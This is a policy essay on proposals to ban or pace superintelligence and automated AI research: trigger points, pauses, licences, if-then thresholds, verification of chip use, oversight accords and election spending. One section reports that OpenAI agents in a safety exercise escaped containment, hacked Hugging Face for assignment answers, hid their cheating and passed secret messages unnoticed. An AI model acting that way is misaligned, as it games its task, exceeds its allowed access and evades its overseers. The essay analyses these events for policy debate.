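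People who support banning superintelligence may feel misled when they read what would trigger the ban. A March 2026 U.S. Senate draft of Sanders's data-centre moratorium quotes the Statement on Superintelligence to support a halt to construction, which many signatories presumably never had in mind. If sponsors often use a statement about superintelligence to justify a much earlier trigger, fewer people will sign the next one.

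### Sparing the products people use

Exempting models already released would let hospitals and banks keep their software, but the ban would still apply to the newest models that companies have not yet released. Fist and Khan note in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them.

The exemption needs a careful rule for updates, because treating every updated model as new would keep a hospital from getting security fixes, while exempting every update would let a company sell a much more capable model as an update. A future cutoff date would also give companies a reason to release whatever they have before then, tested or not. Congress could reduce that incentive by setting the cutoff at the day the bill is introduced.

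A ban could also limit automated AI research inside companies and leave products alone, which is one way to write Casar's skinny bill. The EU's AI Act does roughly the reverse for the practices it prohibits, such as social scoring. Hernández points out that it forbids selling or using such systems but not building them. That would be the wrong approach for superintelligence, because the danger begins inside the laboratory.

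A limit on a few large laboratories would miss research elsewhere. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes Intology, a start-up that aims to automate research and development. Its system beat the human baseline on PostTrainBench, a test of AI research skill, when given a huge amount of computation. So the limit would have to apply to anyone who does enough automated research, and the law would need a threshold after all.

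### Pauses and licences

Some people object more to how long a ban lasts than to when it starts. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wants a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. He still opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

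A pause with a fixed end might win over people like Marcus, but few proposals include a fixed end. The moratorium in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would last until Congress passes safeguards, and Khanna's ban would last until an agency approves the activity. On 7 December, a California state senator introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

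The end date matters because legislatures often fail to act. If Congress does nothing, a pause with a fixed end lapses whether or not AI has become safer, while an open-ended one continues. Companies can also prepare for a known end date. If a two-year pause stopped large training runs but algorithms kept improving tenfold a year, the first run afterwards would be equivalent to a run 100 times as large using algorithms from before the pause. Progress might then come in one jump, which would be harder to manage than many smaller steps.

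A licence makes an activity illegal until a company satisfies a regulator. It can apply from the first day of training without committing anyone to a permanent ban. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred safety standards to a ban. Hawley's testing bill comes close to a licence. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would test models with both blind evaluations and attacks at least as strong as those real users try, and would explore oversight options as extreme as nationalisation. But its daily fines apply to commercial deployment, so a company may already have used a model for research by the time officials test it. Khanna would require a licence for training as well.

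What a licensing rule bans depends on the regulator, who could approve every application and so ban nothing, or reject them all and impose a ban that Congress might never have passed. Licences appeal to supporters partly because each can imagine a regulator who agrees with them.

### The Institute for Progress's if-then proposal

In August, the Institute for Progress, a Washington innovation policy think tank, made a more detailed attempt to avoid choosing between early action and broad support. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) thought the employees' letter on pacing was too vague to guide policy, and wrote *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* in response.

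They find some evidence that companies are close to automating AI research. For example, on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. They are less sure that automation will speed up progress. At the time, Anthropic's benchmarks showed a faster trend, but Epoch AI's didn't. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, so the case for acting is now stronger than when they wrote.

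Their version of pacing is an if-then rule. Experts first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses one, the government encourages it to move computing power and staff out of that research. The company can use those resources to serve customers, build new applications, or do research that makes AI safer or society better able to withstand it.

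Suppose a company uses 40,000 of its 100,000 chips for experiments that AI designs, and its models begin to improve faster than an agreed limit. It might use 20,000 of those chips to give customers faster or cheaper service, and 10,000 to test ways of monitoring its models. The other 10,000 would continue the original research. The company would lose some future progress, but its customers would get an immediate benefit that no ordinary ban can offer.

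The rule could also appeal to people who disagree about the danger. People who think AI research will never accelerate much can accept a limit on rapid acceleration because they expect it never to apply, while people who are worried get a limit that applies in the case they fear. Fist and Khan hope that concrete thresholds will let the two groups compromise in this way.

But pacing research is a much weaker rule than a ban. Fist and colleagues say paced research could still improve AI much faster than today. They want to avoid daily jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos, and a company could respect that limit all the way to superintelligence. Even crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources.

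They have several reasons for stopping short of a ban:

- Advanced AI could bring faster growth and new cures.
- The size of the danger is still uncertain.
- Limits that only American companies obey would help their Chinese rivals.
- Nobody can yet verify a narrow international limit, so an agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres.

They also fear that a crisis would lead frightened politicians to pass a crude measure, and give the proposed moratorium on data centres as an example. They hope that preparing a targeted response now will make that less likely.

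For now, they recommend only policies that meet five criteria:

1. They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be small.
4. They don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries.
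5. They don't create a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

These criteria protect well against serious mistakes. Sanders and Casar's precursor ban would fail the second criterion if it outlawed today's leading models. But none of the five requires a policy to work in time. A ban that started at superintelligence would easily pass the first three, even if it came too late to prevent anything. The criteria are reasonable for judging preparatory steps, but they would be a poor guide to choosing the ban itself.

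The 23 recommendations are mostly about information and technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced AI, would receive at least $84 million a year, have some of its staff inside the leading companies, and write the guidelines containing the thresholds. The government and industry would develop ways to verify how data centres use their chips, and American officials would discuss shared guidelines with China.

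Other recommendations would extend the American lead through export controls and more data centres. A reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that this conflicts with pacing, since it could mean continuing to accelerate frontier AI development. The two aims are in tension, but a lead also gives a country time to slow down. If the American lead is about eight months, as Fist and colleagues estimate, the United States could stop for that long before China caught up, provided nobody stole the leading models.

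### Will anyone set the thresholds?

Officials who promise to set a threshold later may never set it. In January 2024 the US government used emergency powers to collect information from leading AI developers, and in September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. Fist and colleagues mention in a footnote that it never finalised the rule. If officials couldn't finalise a reporting requirement, they will find it harder to finalise a rule that might stop a company's most valuable research.

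Even people who want thresholds have been reluctant to choose them. Fist and colleagues suggest several, including a set rate of improvement, an efficient way to break a major encryption system, and a biological weapon that someone could make with cheap equipment, but they stress that these are illustrations, not proposals. Hernández insists on exact limits but says the same of her own list, which includes autonomous replication and systematic deception. Another example from Fist and colleagues, a misbehaving AI that causes more than a given amount of harm, has the same problem Hernández found in bans defined by outcome.

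Delay in setting the threshold helps opponents of the limit. Before officials choose a number, a company can support the principle without giving anything up. Once it is close to the likely threshold, it knows what a strict one would take away and has a strong reason to lobby for a looser one. Congress could write a provisional threshold into the law, to take effect on a fixed date unless the regulator replaces it with a better one. If the provisional threshold were strict, companies would have a reason to help the regulator finish its work.

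The regulator would also need data. Fist and colleagues list useful measures, such as how much computation goes to experiments designed by AI and how often people review the AI's work. Their list builds partly on *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). But Fist and colleagues would make publishing these figures voluntary, and would require disclosure only about matters such as risk management and incidents. That seems too little for an enforceable threshold, because a company close to the limit would be the least likely to volunteer its figures.

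### How a threshold can fail

#### Staying just under it

Companies may follow the text of a limit while defeating its purpose. Hernández compares this to multinationals that arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law and still get perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. As with Khanna's bill, a company might pass off a manager's signature as human direction. It could also move some of the work to a supplier. Kaplan similarly worries that developers would make a model's training loss look worse.

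A company may find it easier to hide what its chips are doing than to hide the chips themselves. Training and serving customers draw power in different patterns, so a meter outside a data centre might distinguish them, but Fist and colleagues warn that a company could disguise one as the other. Automated research, such as Claude designing its own successor, is also hard to detect because much of it consists of running a finished model, which a meter can't distinguish from serving customers.

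Random checks would help. In one method, an inspector reruns a small share of a data centre's jobs to see whether they match what the company declared. If a company disguises 300 forbidden jobs and the inspector reruns a random 1% of all jobs, the inspector has a 95% chance of picking at least one forbidden job. But rerunning a job doesn't solve the auditor's problem of telling safety experiments from capability experiments. The tools are also at an early stage, and by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how AI chips are used.

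#### Rushing to reach it first

A threshold can speed up the work it is meant to stop. If companies expect a ban to start in a year and to exempt whatever exists by then, each has a reason to build a model above the threshold before the deadline. The company that succeeds gets a legal model that nobody else may build. Barring companies from using exempt models for AI research would remove much of that advantage while keeping products based on those models available.

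Companies also rush when they expect their rivals to. Giansiracusa, the mathematician who doubts that AI is accelerating, told Scientific American in June that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. By September, Cappelletti's Associated Press report listed Musk among the industry leaders who wanted more government oversight. Wanting oversight falls well short of agreeing to slow down, but it makes Giansiracusa's certainty look excessive. Clark thinks any slowdown would need companies to share information and outsiders to verify it, much as in nuclear arms control.

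#### Arguing about the measurement

Many companies already have thresholds. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose safety policies cover AI that improves AI. But each company defines its own threshold and usually judges for itself whether it has been met. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy described the danger as "misuse" of models that can accelerate AI progress, which doesn't obviously include the company's own planned research.

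In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon had reached neither of the company's two thresholds for automated AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave Google DeepMind a 31% chance of reporting that it had crossed one before the end of 2027. Lifland and his co-authors expect a superhuman AI researcher somewhere in the industry by then. The two forecasts are compatible, because another company may be in the lead and because Google DeepMind may cross a threshold without reporting it.

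A law therefore needs to specify who takes the measurement and whether research may continue while the result is disputed. If it may, a company gains by prolonging the dispute, and the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold lasted for months. Pausing research wastes time and money if the alarm is false, but that mistake is easier to reverse than wrongly letting research continue. Lawmakers can limit the losses by stopping only the research that AI directs, for a few weeks at a time, while companies keep selling their existing models.

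## Should a late ban be won first and tightened afterwards?

Campaigners could first win a ban on superintelligence, drawing on the broad alliance behind the Statement, and then move its trigger earlier as people become more worried. This would put off the argument about thresholds. The tightening would probably follow an accident or an alarming forecast, and legislators who had already accepted the principle of a ban would only have to change a definition.

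Some people who want a much earlier trigger have signed the Statement despite its later one. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft agreement would forbid training runs far smaller than the leading companies'. According to thezvi, Soares would have worded the Statement differently but signed it to avoid quarrelling over small differences. Mowshowitz felt the same, and thinks such a statement needn't ask for any particular policy in the short term, because people first need to see how many others object to building superintelligence under present conditions.

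*Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that rebroadcasts Tegmark's debate with Ball, opens with similar reasoning from the host, who also signed. He particularly opposes rushing to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, but accepts that nobody yet knows enough to write perfect policy language. He adds that the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese laboratory, signed too.

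### Does the order matter?

The invented numbers from the earlier comparison can also be used to compare sequences. A late ban had a 30% chance of passing and a 20% chance of working, while an early ban had a 10% chance of passing and a 70% chance of working.

| Plan | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ask only for the late ban | 6% |
| Ask only for the early ban | 7% |
| Win the late ban, with a 10% chance of tightening it in time | 7.5% |
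| Win the late ban, with a 50% chance of tightening it in time | 13.5% |
| Ask for the early ban, and settle for the late one if that fails | 12.4% |

Winning a late ban first and tightening it afterwards looks better than asking for one ban and giving up if it fails, but less attractive when compared with asking for the early ban first and falling back on the late one. To beat that fallback plan, it needs a better than 43% chance of the ban being tightened in time. That threshold would fall to about 31% if a failed early campaign cut the late ban's chance of passing from 30% to 20%.

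The argument for passing a late ban first depends on how likely legislators are to tighten it afterwards and how much damage an early defeat would do.

### What waiting costs

The main argument against starting late is that more people come to depend on the AI that an earlier trigger would restrict. Suppose a bank gives a coding agent to a team of 50 programmers. In the first year, it could stop using the agent and lose little. Three years later, the team has shrunk to 15, and nobody left understands the older software. The same ban would now do the bank far more harm, so the bank has a much stronger reason to lobby against it.

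Investors' stakes grow too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If pension funds came to own a fifth of a $2 trillion company, a law that halved its value would cost their savers $200 billion, and many of those savers would be voters with no other stake in AI.

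Delay also makes an earlier trigger harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread and their supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen, so inspectors will have more places to search. Tegmark made a related point in 2023 when he compared smaller, more efficient models to nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase.

Passing a late ban and tightening it afterwards requires two laws, and even one can take years, as the EU's AI Act did. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are roughly right, Congress may have time for only one, and it would be a mistake for that law to use a trigger that campaigners already expect to replace.

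Waiting would help only if resentment of AI grew faster than dependence on it.

### Three targets in four years

The campaign didn't follow the order that the sequencing argument recommends. The signatories of the March 2023 letter started with a very early trigger, a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Neither the pause nor the moratorium happened, and The Decoder judged in 2025 that the letter had made no difference to the industry's pace.

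Tegmark said six months after the letter that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main aim, according to *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), was to let people discuss slowing down without being branded "Luddite scaremongers". He thought the letter had achieved this, since the Senate was holding hearings and politicians felt free to ask questions. He defended the trigger as a way to give policymakers time to write safety standards, and pointed out that it covered only "ever more gigantic models".

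In October 2025 the same organisation changed its target to superintelligence itself, explaining that people want useful AI. Hardin writes that the signatories were calling for controllable tools in health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". Hardin doesn't mention the 2023 letter or present the new target as the first stage of something stricter. The organisers may have chosen it partly to attract a wider alliance, but that is a guess based on the result.

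Sanders and Casar moved back towards precursors in September 2026, citing a series of incidents in which companies lost control of their models, and the companies' own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development", and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development", if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely. The sponsors presented their bill as a way to make the companies keep those promises.

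The Future of Life Institute was also moving towards earlier limits. When Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement in June 2026, Aguirre welcomed the idea of slowing "certain developmental pathways", according to the institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026). In September the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. That was less than a year after the Statement, and no government had adopted even the late ban.

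Nobody has yet tested whether passing a late ban makes an earlier one easier to pass. But the early defeat of the 2023 letter didn't stop its organisers from assembling a much more varied alliance 31 months later. And although the Statement hasn't become law, it has lent support to an earlier trigger, because Sanders quoted it in his March 2026 draft on data centres. Both facts weaken the case for holding back an early proposal until a late one has passed.

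### What the Hugging Face breach changed

Sanders and Casar put the most emphasis on an incident that came to light in July 2026. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to their assignment. Axios reports that they also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking the rules. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the effort took four and a half days and reached four outside organisations, including Hugging Face. According to Sanders, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

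Politicians reacted quickly. By late September, possible presidential candidates had "rushed in recent weeks" to publish AI proposals, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). Sanders had hosted a briefing for senators and attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Bannon. But he held his position before the breach. He had proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, and Axios called his September demand for a pause a renewed one.

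Public opinion has not made a comparable jump. Polls since the breach have not found a clear rise in the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast. Support for a pause has also been flat. In September 2023, Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and a pause combined with a superintelligence ban was about as popular three years later. The questions differed too much for the polls to reveal a small change, and people may now care more about an opinion they already held. Still, if two-thirds of the public wanted a pause in 2023, campaigners were waiting for politicians to act rather than for voters to become worried.

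Another problem with relying on incidents is that they tend to produce rules against whatever has just gone wrong, which in 2026 was hacking. Automated AI research may cause no accident until very late. A company could double its pace of research, then double it again, with every experiment running as planned and nothing newsworthy happening. Tightening a ban after each scare might therefore leave automated research, the most important precursor, until last.

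### Promises without a trigger

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, bears the marks of that summer. It contains a clause on models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out. It describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

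1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an outside auditor who checks them independently
4. a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of this sets a trigger, so a company could follow every step, report honestly that its model had begun to automate AI research, and carry on. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

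The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility, which leaves little for Congress to do. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord will have made a stricter law less likely. On 3 December the White House set deadlines under the accord, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies must form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards are due a month later. These steps are progress on oversight, but they do not limit what anyone may build.

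Burnham, Britain's prime minister, came closer to naming a trigger on 30 November, when he called AI that improves itself without human direction a "tipping point" and asked governments to agree that people must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20 in 2027. They cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The AI Security Institute, which briefed Burnham, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

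| Document | Legal force | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | None | Training a model more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None | Superintelligence |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | None unless it becomes law | Several, including precursor abilities |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | None |
| Burnham's call, November 2026 | None | None, though it names self-improvement as the danger |

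Two months after rejecting a superintelligence ban, Burnham's government discussed a precursor, automated research, in a speech. It had by then talked with its own experts and the heads of AI companies. This is a good counterexample to the idea that politicians must accept a ban on superintelligence before they will discuss earlier triggers. It also suggests that expert warnings can draw attention to automated research without an accident. But discussing a precursor in a speech is much easier than banning it.

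### Money against an earlier trigger

If growing dependence on AI protects the industry, its election spending should be one of the first things to check. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 cycle. The biggest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman of OpenAI is another large donor. The network's main rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards.

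They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry did worse in November. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI and cryptocurrency money together and finds that the side it supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called.

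These results are weaker evidence of a revolt against AI than they look. In all nine of White's losses, a Republican lost to a Democrat, so a national swing to the Democrats could explain them just as well. The largest sum by far, more than $64 million in Ohio, came from cryptocurrency companies. Leading the Future had also mostly avoided close contests. An Intercept analysis, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

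Even so, a network that started with about $100 million finished with just over $20 million and few victories it could use to intimidate legislators. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The industry was not too powerful to regulate in November 2026, which undercuts the strongest version of the argument about waiting, that it soon would be.

The safety side's funding may be a bigger worry for campaigners who plan to tighten a ban later. Anthropic can support testing and audits without much harm to its business, but its plans depend on using AI to improve AI. If campaigners try to extend a ban from superintelligence to automated AI research, they may turn one of their richest allies into an opponent.

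### Tightening in six stages

Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might build up to the agreement proposed in their paper. They call the path a hypothetical scenario and don't recommend it or give dates.

| Stage | What the two governments do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Declare some uses of AI off limits, promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and start tracking chips |
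| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important systems, and warn each other before large training runs |
| 3 | Negotiate a cap on training, and test ways to verify how each side uses its chips |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into force |
| 5 | Direct research towards making superintelligence safe |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely, using what the research has found |

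The staged plan differs from passing a late ban and tightening it, because none of its stages forbids only superintelligence. Governments would begin with weak commitments and strengthen them, whereas campaigners for a late ban would start with a strong commitment that applies to almost nothing. The staged plan lets officials learn to find chips and check declarations before anyone depends on the results, but it doesn't limit AI development until Stage 4.

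The early stages probably wouldn't survive a loss of political interest. Most of the first two stages consists of voluntary steps that governments can quietly stop taking. A president could skip a yearly report without breaking a treaty, and the other side would then have little reason to send its next one. The chip records would also go out of date. If the world's computing power doubled every year, a register that officials neglected for three years would cover about an eighth of it.

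Past voluntary promises are not encouraging. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to promise, among other things, internal and external testing before releasing their products, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Five of the six companies in Trump's accord had made that promise, and three years later their new promise of internal and outside checks was still voluntary.

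Anthropic loosened its commitments. In 2023 it said it would pause the scaling of its models or delay their deployment if they outpaced its safeguards. By June 2026 a new policy left it "significantly less constrained by its own rules", Fortune (2026) reported, though the policy also committed the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Anthropic defended the change as a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions, and governments would be tempted to drop Stages 1 and 2 under the same conditions.

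A step is more likely to last if it stays in force without anyone having to act. Scher and colleagues mention one such option, hardware locks that disable chips unless several countries keep approving their licences. If one government lost interest and left, the others could withhold approval and disable its chips. But this option is part of the finished agreement, and even a treaty with penalties can fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

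The work on locks could start much earlier. Scher and colleagues already want the US government to develop chips that can report their location and accept remote limits on their use. Officials who care only about smuggling also have reason to want these chips, so that part of the plan could keep its funding after interest in superintelligence fades.
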